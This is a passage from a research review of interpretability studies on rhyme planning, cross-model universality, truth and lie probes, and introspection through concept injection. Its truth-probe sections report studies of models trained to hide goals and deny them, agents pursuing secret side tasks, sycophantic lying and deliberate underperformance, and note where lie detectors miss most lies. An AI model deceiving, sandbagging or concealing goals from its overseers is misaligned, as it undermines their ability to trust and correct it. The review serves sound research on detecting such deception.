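| Hanna and Ameisen | A particular word or concept, including a rhyme sound | The later word and wording that prepares for it | The larger Qwen-3 models fix the rhyme early but rarely prepare for it |
| Maar and colleagues | Any property of the later word | The later word and wording that makes it likelier | All 23 models plan, the small ones weakly |
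| Ma and Rui | The rhyme, at a given position | The rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |

Much of the conflict between "not universal" and "universal" comes from the different standards in the second column. Nainani and colleagues look for a particular word, whereas Maar and colleagues also accept a sound. Gemma-2-2B had features for the sound of the rhyme, so it could fail the first standard and pass the second without any disagreement about what happens inside it. Whether an early commitment to a sound counts as a plan depends on how "planning" is defined, as does whether one word of preparation, as in "an accountant", is enough.

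Other disagreements are factual. A better experiment could settle whether the wording of Qwen-3's second lines favours the rhyme. Where a model stores the rhyme is also a factual question, and the two studies that compared positions agree where they overlap. It is harder to say how unusual Haiku is, because its weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, and because Lindsey and colleagues used a more elaborate tool than the studies of 23 and 14 models did. None of these papers covers the strongest current models. If planning grows with scale, the weak results from small models are a poor guide to what the strongest can do.

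"Universal mechanism" is too strong even under the most lenient definition. Maar and colleagues tested models from only three companies. The models shared an effect on behaviour, but the position of the rhyme information varied from model to model, and in Gemma 2 9B the heads that carried a rhyme forward contributed little when the model answered questions. The evidence supports the more modest claim that some preparation for later words is common in open models.

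### What two models can have in common

Asking whether two models share a mechanism is ambiguous until someone says in what respect. Trott proposes five:

- Function: the components do the same job in both models.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Position: they are in similar layers, counted either absolutely or as a fraction of the model's depth.
- Relations: they connect to other components in similar ways, as induction heads depend on previous token heads.
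- Configuration: they correspond to similar regions or structures among the model's weights.

Trott regards only the first as strictly necessary. A head's number within its layer isn't on the list because the numbering is arbitrary. As Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, nobody should expect head 2 of layer 4 to do the same job after the model has been retrained from a different random start.

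Trott studied when and where previous token heads develop in 36 Pythia models, nine at each of four sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting weights. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all 36, after about 1,000 training steps, though slightly earlier in the larger models. The layers they appeared in varied much more, even among models of the same size. A claim about when these heads appear would therefore be more likely to hold for a new Pythia model than a claim about where they appear.

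Trott deliberately chose an easy case, with a very simple mechanism and closely related models, and measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. Trott also argues that theories of this kind will still be necessary once automated tools can find the circuits in every new model, because researchers would need a vocabulary for describing how those circuits resemble one another.

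### One task, three families

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared circuits across model families on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". This resembles the year-span task, but the model answers yes or no instead of continuing a sentence. They used six models that answered at least 98% of the questions correctly: four Qwen models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

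In Qwen2.5-3B, two attention heads in layer 24 had the largest effects when patched. Bhardia and colleagues plotted the model's activity along the two directions in which it varied most. Prompts with the answers "yes" and "no" were mixed together before layer 24 and formed separate groups after it. The heads therefore seemed to produce the answer, not just pass it on. The same two heads had the largest effects for numbers with two, four and eight digits.

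The other three Qwen models each had one or two heads with the same function. The head numbers differed, but in all four models the layer was between 60% and 67% of the way through the network. In Llama and Gemma, the two groups of prompts had separated before the layer with the most influential head, so that head was probably amplifying an answer computed earlier.

Bhardia and colleagues also say that the computation is spread over more heads in Llama and Gemma than in Qwen. Their scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama. The top head in Llama restored 23% of the difference between the right and wrong answers, and the next one 9%. In Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 22% and 13%, and two more heads scored almost as high as the second, so by this measure the computation is less concentrated in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama.

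The difference in timing is better supported, though it too depends on the method. A plot of two directions can miss information that lies in other directions, so the Qwen models may also represent the answer earlier than it seems. Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that Llama and Gemma may contain circuits that their tools could not detect. They have shown that a description of the Qwen circuit doesn't fit the other two models, but not how those models compare numbers.

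Their results also affect how much each additional model adds to a general claim. After the first Qwen model, the other three added little evidence about Llama or Gemma. Hanna and Ameisen's five models are all from the Qwen-3 family, so they give good evidence that planning grows with size in that family but much weaker evidence about other families. But one model doesn't always represent its family. Ma and Rui could not change the rhyme at the line break in Gemma-3-12B at all, so testing only that model would have missed the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B.

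## From one set of statements to truth and lying in general

The planning studies used probes to predict a rhyme. Other researchers train probes to predict something much broader, whether a statement is true. They hope to detect when a model writes something it represents as false, but each probe learns from one particular set of labelled statements.

### How a truth probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and recorded the model's activity at the final full stop. In each of the model's 32 layers, that activity is a list of 4,096 numbers. For each layer they fitted a formula that turns the list into a probability:

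P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (h − μ)))

*h* is the activity for one sentence, μ is the average over the training sentences, and *w* is a list of 4,096 weights. The dot product multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until true sentences get high probabilities and false ones get low ones. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers call it a truth direction. A simpler method subtracts the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that this works reasonably well, though fitted probes were more accurate.

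The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones, and at 0 it always does. An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the probe's scores are closely related to truth, but with the sign reversed.

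### The claim of a truth direction

The idea that models have a truth direction dates from about 2023. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Burns and colleagues found one without labels by using the logical relation between a statement and its negation. Marks and Tegmark then reported that truth has a linear structure in several model families, and that a direction found on one subject also works on others.

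Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of the Marks and Tegmark result could come from the wording of the statements. Garg trained classifiers on short runs of letters and words from each statement, without access to any model's activity. On most of the datasets, the classifiers did about as well as guessing, but on two that compare numbers, they were right 97% to 99% of the time. A high probe score on those two datasets therefore shows very little about the model.

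Transfer between datasets held up much better. A wording classifier trained on the number comparisons got 49% of a set of Spanish–English translations right, while the published probes got 97%. The probes therefore achieved most of the possible improvement over wording:

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

Word patterns in statements comparing numbers don't help with statements about translations, so a transfer test rules out shortcuts that a test on the original dataset would miss. Garg found no similar evidence against shortcuts for probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. Classifiers based on wording did about as well as the probes, because the conversations contained deliberate clues. The probes' scores therefore don't show whether the model represents these attributes.

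### When a "not" reverses the result

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, then tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". On plain statements, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they consistently scored true statements as false. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well.

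A probe would behave this way if it had learned only whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and France do, which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the model's activity lies along a direction that reverses with "not" and along one that doesn't. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 and 0.1, respectively. At layer 12 they were equal, and in deeper layers the direction unaffected by "not" had the larger share.

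Bürger and colleagues had earlier studied only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space, with one dimension for each kind of direction. Poulis and colleagues argue that this describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of truth directions. A conclusion drawn from one layer can thus be too broad, as can one drawn from a single prompt template or model.

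### Harder statements and other tasks

The middle-layer probes also had limits. Some statements required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The information was therefore present in linear form, but the probe trained on lists of two had not learned to capture it.

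Similar subject matter did not reliably predict whether a probe would transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities, but its performance fell sharply on sums with two or three steps. Poulis and colleagues attribute the failures to the number of intermediate results the model has to keep track of. They could not rule out an effect of length, because the harder statements are also longer. They tested four small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

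Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They asked three models questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and trained probes to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. The probes transferred between similar datasets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between other datasets. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself.

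They also compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) ones. Most pairs were below 0.5. Calling these pairs "orthogonal" is loose, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. They concluded that models probably have several geometries of truth that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

One of their own results makes "irreconcilable" doubtful. A single linear probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. Their labels also measure something different from those of Poulis and colleagues. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer may represent that answer as true, so a probe could correctly detect that representation and still fail to predict whether the answer is right.

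### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile the reports of general and task-specific truth directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
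- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, in which the model judges whether an action was wrong.

Another model generated most of the true statements and their false counterparts. Some false versions added "not" and others changed a number or a name, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting negation.

Ying and colleagues also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again after a supposed expert had endorsed a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. In the matching honest cases, the expert endorsed the model's original answer.

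For expectation-inverted lying, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects false statements, the researchers counted a true statement as the lie. This was meant to separate literal truth from honesty, which coincide in most datasets. But a model that states a fact while playing a dishonest character may not be lying.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on any one of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, and on some earlier tests of deception, including insider trading and deliberate underperformance. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on the two new datasets of lies. On the expectation-inverted statements, where the labels are reversed, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 and one that tracked lying would score near 1, so a score of 0.55 fits neither.

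In the opposite direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary truth types. In its training examples, the true statements were the lies, and this reversal partly carried over.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it performed about as well in each domain as the best specialised probe. So a single direction can separate true from false and honest from dishonest across all of these datasets, though probes trained on only one dataset often fail to find it.

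They also found more specific directions. When they found a direction that worked in every domain, they removed it from the model's activity and trained another probe on what was left. They found five such directions, all at right angles to one another. After removing these and the directions that only some domains share, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance in the others. They hypothesize that truth directions form a spectrum from general to partly shared to specific.

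Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to change this arrangement. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is correlational, and in the Qwen models they tested, the directions changed in a corresponding way only when they trained the probe with a different setting.

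### Why transfer does not settle whether a general direction exists

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and the most useful feature on one dataset need not be the most general one. Imagine a model whose activity has three coordinates: a shared one, one that matters for statements about cities, and one that matters for arithmetic. Suppose truth has these effects:

| | Shared coordinate | City coordinate | Arithmetic coordinate |
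|---|---|---|---|
| True minus false, cities | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| True minus false, arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If each probe is the difference between the averages for true and false statements, the city probe points along (1, 3, 0) and the arithmetic probe along (1, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 1/10, so they are nearly orthogonal. Suppose also that the city coordinate varies widely among arithmetic statements for reasons unrelated to truth. The city probe gives that coordinate the most weight, so it will do little better than chance on arithmetic. But the shared first coordinate still separates true from false in both domains, and a probe trained on both would tend to use it. Failed transfer therefore shows that a particular probe is not general, but a general direction may still exist.

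It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer a single representation of truth where the model has several. Without the shared coordinate, the model in the example represents truth separately in each domain. But if the arithmetic coordinate stays constant in statements about cities, and the city coordinate stays constant in statements about arithmetic, a probe that adds the two works perfectly in both domains. This probe would probably fail in a third domain. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues found that adding the weights of their seven separate probes produced a probe that performed about as well as one trained on all seven datasets. Success in every domain used for training is therefore weak evidence that the model has a single representation of truth.

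Cosine similarity can't decide between these cases. Ying and colleagues found values near 0 even between definitional and empirical truth, where a probe transferred almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Activity in the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 dimensions but varies along only a small fraction of them. Two probes can have quite different weights in the other dimensions without this affecting their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore used a version that gives more weight to dimensions in which the activity varies:

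similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the activity on the test statements. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe will also do well. The measure also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so researchers cannot use it to predict whether a detector will work on a kind of lie nobody has collected examples of yet.

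It does weaken the geometric argument that Azizian and colleagues made from low cosines. Their transfer failures remain, since they measured those directly.

### Does broader training data solve the problem?

If narrow data produces narrow probes, more varied data is the obvious remedy. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which differ in topic or format and include ordinary chats, deception games and work with software tools. They target knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. This excludes true but misleading statements. In nearly all the training examples, the transcript or common knowledge shows that the statement is false.

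They trained four types of probe, from linear probes averaged over six layers to a small transformer that reads many layers and positions at once. They then tested the probes in settings that were not in the training data.

| Setting | What the probes had to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks of agents (models that act through software tools) | Ordinary steps, and steps after the agent has begun a secret side task | Up to 0.987 and 0.980 |
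| Hints | Answers that the model changed to fit a hint, and answers that it would have given anyway | Close to 1 for the transformer probe in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters |
| Political censorship | False and truthful answers by Chinese models to 90 sensitive questions | At least 0.98, except in the smallest model |
| Hidden goals | False and honest denials by eight models trained to conceal a goal | 0.90 to 0.997 for five models, 0.63 to 0.83 for three |

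These results are impressive, and in the hidden-goal tests the visible text cannot explain all of them. In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal that only one of them had, and a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

But the settings are more alike than they appear in the table. In the agent tests, the experimenters added a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in "No" as the model's reply, then "Yes", and compared the probe's scores for the two. The probe therefore only had to detect whether a denial would be a lie, not sabotage in the action itself. They also used follow-up questions in the tests with hints and hidden goals, and about three-quarters of the training examples have the same form.

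This also limits the comparison with Ying and colleagues, whose narrow probes failed on sycophantic lying. Changing an answer to fit a hint resembles that kind of lying, but Ying and colleagues tested the changed answer itself, while Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a later claim about whether the model would have given the same answer without help.

In an appendix experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues separated the effect of variety from that of quantity by holding the number of training examples fixed and varying the number of families. They tested the probes on one of the agent benchmarks. Of 108 comparisons, 16 showed a clear gain from more families and one showed a clear loss. Most of the gains came with 6,000 examples, usually from using more than one family. With 39,000 examples, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Adding examples improved every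 type of probe.

This study is good evidence that a large dataset helps, but weak evidence that variety does. Variety may matter more than the experiment shows, since 19 of the 28 families share the follow-up format and may not differ much in relevant ways. The experimenters also couldn't test a very large dataset from a single family, because no family had more than about 7,500 usable examples.

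### What the detectors still miss

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many lies at a practical threshold. For one hidden-goal model, the transformer probe had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 17% of the lies with 2% false alarms. On one agent benchmark, with 1% false alarms, the best probe caught 73% of the relevant steps in the largest Qwen model, 46% in Nemotron-3 Ultra and 14% in the smallest Qwen model.

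The lowest AUROC, 0.63, was for a model trained to underperform on mathematics questions in English and to deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it. When they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but a detector that works only after the model has displayed the behaviour is less useful for uncovering it.

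A probe may also add little to what the model's own output reveals. In the hidden-goal tests, the experimenters asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the transformer probe's.

### What each study supports

The claims in this table run roughly from the narrowest to the broadest.

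| Study | Strongest claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | Whether an answer is correct is decodable on each dataset, often by a probe that fails on other datasets | Whether the datasets share a direction |
| Poulis and colleagues | In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, one direction separates true from false facts about cities, with or without "not" | Statements that need several steps of working |
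| Garg, on Marks and Tegmark | A truth direction transfers between some sets of simple statements, and their wording doesn't explain it | Harder statements and lies |
| Ying and colleagues | One linear probe can work across five truth types and several kinds of lying if it has examples of each | New kinds of lying |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Probes can detect many false denials in settings absent from their training data, mainly in large models | Lies without a follow-up question, and misleading truths |

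None of these results establishes that models have a general representation of truth and use it. To test whether a model uses its truth directions, Ying and colleagues intervened on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They steered the model along a truth direction and measured the change in this quantity:

ln P(right answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one domain raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. The test may also have been unfair to the general direction, which combines factual truth with sycophancy, because the questions covered only facts. Ying and colleagues offer another explanation: the general direction may be a combination of specific ones that a probe can read, while only the specific directions affect what the model writes.

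## From reports about planted concepts to introspection

A truth probe lets a researcher read a model's internal activity. Researchers call a model's ability to report on that activity itself introspection. A model with this ability could explain its decisions or report its uncertainty. Asking a model what it is thinking doesn't test for introspection, because models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and can imitate those descriptions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore planted a known concept in a model's activity and checked whether the model reported it.

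### Planting a concept

The method, concept injection, is a form of steering. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activity for the same prompt with other words:

vector = activity for "bread" − average activity for other words

In a new conversation, the experimenter told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The experimenter multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activity in one layer from just before the question until the end of the reply.

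A reply counted as a success if the model wrote coherently, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order mattered because steered models drift towards the planted topic, so a model that had already written about bread could guess from its own words that the concept had been planted.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine commercial models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials, and the others did worse. None of the nine claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Base models often made such false claims, and none had a success rate higher than its own false-positive rate. Some failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

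Lindsey sets four criteria for an introspective report:

1. Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description.
3. Internality: the influence does not pass through text that the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in that state, and does not just put the state into words.

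A model steered towards "love" might write "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the most likely next word, which would fail the fourth criterion. Answering whether it has an unexpected thought requires a further step, but Lindsey concedes that a correct answer is only indirect evidence.

The paper also acknowledges that each experiment used "only one or a small number of prompt templates", and that the results probably depend on which templates were chosen. It suggests that the most mundane explanation is a set of separate circuits, each for one narrow kind of report. The abstract makes the broader claim that current models "possess some functional introspective awareness of their own internal states", though it adds that this awareness is highly unreliable and depends on context.

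### Seven prompts

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, tried seven versions of the prompt on two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Invites the model to discuss any concept it likes if it detects nothing | Moderate detection, no false positives |
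| Understates how often injections occur and urges caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Rewards detection but penalises naming a concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Demands a rigid answer format | Much less detection in Gemma, but not in Qwen |
| Leaves out the explanation and asks if the model notices anything unusual | Less detection, more false positives |
| Describes injected thoughts as strong associations | Less detection, more false positives |

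Detection is therefore fairly robust to rewording. The second and fourth versions are the most informative because they make it unlikely that a steered model claims to detect a thought only as a pretext for talking about the concept. But the abstract reports no false positives "across diverse prompts and dialogue formats", which is true of only some of them. The last two prompts in the table and two of the six dialogue formats led Gemma to make things up.

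Low detection rates can also come from training. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activity, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 11% to 64%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7%. Assistants learn to deny having thoughts, which apparently suppresses many correct reports.

### A tendency to say yes

The false-positive rates above come from trials without an injection. They can't rule out the possibility that adding a vector simply makes a model more likely to say yes. A model with that bias would report thoughts only after injections, and would seem introspective under any wording of the question. This is why the case depends more on control conditions than on the number of prompts. Experimenters need to ask, during an injection, a question whose answer is plainly no:

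effect = (rise in "yes" to the question about thoughts) − (rise in "yes" to the control question)

Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions of this kind, and injections did not make it say yes more often. But Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that a bias towards yes explained the whole effect in small models. Injections pushed the answer to "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" towards yes as much as they pushed the answer to the question about thoughts.

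Macar and colleagues found evidence against such a simple bias in Gemma. They subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference. For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported a thought whichever vector they subtracted. Reversing the subtraction gives the opposite vector, and two opposite vectors could not both trigger detection if it depended on one direction that promotes "yes".

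Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the most thorough controls, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 54% of coherent trials and Llama on 32%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but they ran only 30 such trials for Qwen, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 10%.

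Unrelated factual questions revealed little bias, but questions with the same framing as the original revealed more. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half the trials they would let it feel that it had hands, and in one setting it claimed to have hands 29% of the time. Asked in the same way whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes on 16% of trials. They also showed it a transcript and asked whether the model in the transcript had received an injection. At many layers, it said yes about as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence either way.

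At those layers, Qwen's reports about itself are not good evidence of introspection. At some other layers, Qwen reported its own injections more often than it said yes to any control question, and Lederman and Mahowald base their case on these layers. An effect remains, but its size depends heavily on the control question.

Controls can have their own confounds. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the gap between reports about Qwen and reports about another model as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its own states. But the prompt about the other model was longer. When they put the question about Qwen into a similarly long prompt, its reports in early layers fell to about the level of those about the other model. A gap often remained when the prompt about another model was short, but Lederman and Mahowald had lost confidence in their original interpretation.

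### Noticing and naming

Qwen named the right concept on at most 14% of trials at any layer, far below its best detection rate. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the model had some access to the content, its wrong guesses would resemble the planted concept. But their grading instructions counted closely related words as correct, which weakens this argument because only unrelated words were left among the wrong guesses.

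Their other evidence is better. When they stopped steering before the reply began, Qwen detected injections about as often, but at the later layers it mentioned the concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. At one layer, they came after about 43 words, compared with 12 for wrong names. Both results suggest that the model first detects a change, and that continued steering then pushes it towards the right word. Macar and colleagues found that detection and naming depend on largely different mechanisms in Gemma.

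Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested whether steering explains the naming. They studied six models that process images as well as text, making the same injection in two conditions. In the first they asked about injected thoughts, and in the second they asked only for the first word that came to mind. Gemma 3 27B named the concept 31% of the time in the first condition and 3% in the second, so ordinary steering does not seem to account for its success. The four other models that could follow the second prompt named the concept no more often when asked about thoughts.

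The Gemma result depends on the wording of one control prompt, and wording can change which word a model names. Without any injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen gave "apple" a 97% probability after "Name a word" but only 2% after "Name the first word that comes to mind". A more inviting control prompt might have produced more correct names through steering alone.

Gemma's detection rate also fell from 45% to 15% when a picture of an unrelated object accompanied the injection. Under a paraphrased prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures shown without an injection, naming associations such as "temptation" for an apple. Rewording the prompt can therefore make the reports much less reliable, but only trials without an injection could show that these reports were false.

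### Altered activity or unusual input

A model might detect that something is odd without detecting that anyone has altered its activity. In Lindsey's experiment, something is odd on exactly the trials where the activity has been altered. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two in *Can LLMs Introspect?* with a third kind of trial, in which they left the activity alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept.

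When the only answers were an injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, like Claude, detected a fair number of injections with few false positives. But they also often reported an injection when the prompt only described an obsession. Neither answer fitted those trials, so a second test, in which Singh and colleagues added the option that someone had manipulated the text, is more informative. In that test, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the first test and failed the second.

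Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first, privileged access, requires a model's report to depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Concept injection meets this condition, but some other experiments do not. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activity. Simple classifiers predicted the labels just as well using only the representations of the input words, before the model had processed them in context.

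The second condition is that the model represents something about its own representations. Accuracy can't establish this, because a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold could be very accurate without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

The experiment shows that, in these open models, success on the original task is compatible with a general sensitivity to anything irregular. As Singh and colleagues say, the results do not show that models lack introspection. A real monitor could register a state without identifying its source, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on the Claude models.

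### Locating the change

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten words in a prompt, or nowhere. Instead of answering yes or no, the model had to give the word's label or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, against 10% for guessing. These figures are for the concepts that did best in a preliminary round, so they overstate performance on an ordinary concept. The results also varied with the labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

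Patching identified two groups of attention heads. The 32 gate heads, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports a position at all. One or two router heads in a later layer help select the position. When Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' activity from an injection at one word with the router heads' activity from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' word about 40% of the time and the gate heads' word less than 5% of the time. Restoring normal activity in the gate heads suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried a location.

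Macar and colleagues asked open-ended questions about thoughts. They also found components that suppress reports, but these were in the multilayer perceptron blocks, and no single attention head mattered. The two tasks may depend on different parts of a model, which is a reason not to call either set of components the mechanism of introspection.

Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. They count detecting an internally caused anomaly as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. This part of the disagreement is about how to define introspection, so no experiment will settle it.

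The difficulty of the task still matters. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector into one of nine sentences and compared a model's answer with a linear probe's answer based on the model's activity. They followed OLMo 3 32B, an open model, through its training.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
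| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The comparison is uneven because the probe learned from labelled examples, which the model didn't have. But the probe scored 37% before any training, and the location could also be recovered in other networks with random weights, even 256 tokens after the altered sentence. An injection leaves an obvious trace simply because of how a transformer passes information along. A model could learn to report this trace without having access to much else.

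In the work on prompts, Macar and colleagues found that base models could not tell injected trials from normal ones, and that the ability appeared only when training used pairs of better and worse replies. Given the base model's success, this finding seems to hold for answering an open question about thoughts, but not for choosing the altered sentence from a list.

### Information that does not reach the answer

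*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a negative result from eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The models did no better than guessing when asked whether anything had changed in their computation, with an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials. Probes detected the change with 96% and 75% accuracy in two of the models, so the information was available in those two but did not reach their answers. Another model, trained on this kind of report, correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones, which shows that the test could detect success.

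Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, but it stated lower confidence after a real intervention. Its stated confidence distinguished trials with a real intervention from those without one with an AUROC of 0.647.

The abstract concludes that current open models are unable to introspect, which is scope inflation from a negative result. The largest model tested had 15 billion parameters, whereas Lederman and Mahowald found that models with 235 and 405 billion could detect injections, and Zou and colleagues found that small models could locate one. Accuracy also depends on the layer where the concept is injected. In the released OLMo model, Rubin and colleagues measured 90% accuracy for injections in the first layer and 38% for equally strong ones at layer 6.

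### What "introspection" covers

Some of these conclusions conflict only because the authors use one word for different abilities.

| Study | What counts as introspection |
|---|---|
| Lindsey | An accurate report caused by the internal state it describes; in the main test, noticing and naming a planted concept |
| Macar and colleagues | Reporting injections more often than false alarms |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Noticing an injection, with or without knowing its content |
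| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Noticing and naming a planted concept without describing it as visible |
| Zou and colleagues | Noticing an internal change and locating it |
| Ferrara | Reporting a change in ways that the prompt, the output and general disruption can't explain |
| Singh and colleagues | Representing one's own representations, beyond ordinary processing |
| Rubin and colleagues | Broad access to one's own computation, such as would support faithful explanations |

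The best-supported claim is that certain models can detect a disturbance at certain layers. The evidence that models can also name the planted concept correctly, beyond what steering alone would explain, comes mainly from the Gemma result. Neither finding establishes that a model can report its own states when nobody has interfered with them.

The evidence from more ordinary conditions is thin. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the planted concept. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked for captions of real photographs during an injection, and the planted object appeared in up to 87% of the captions as if it were in the picture.

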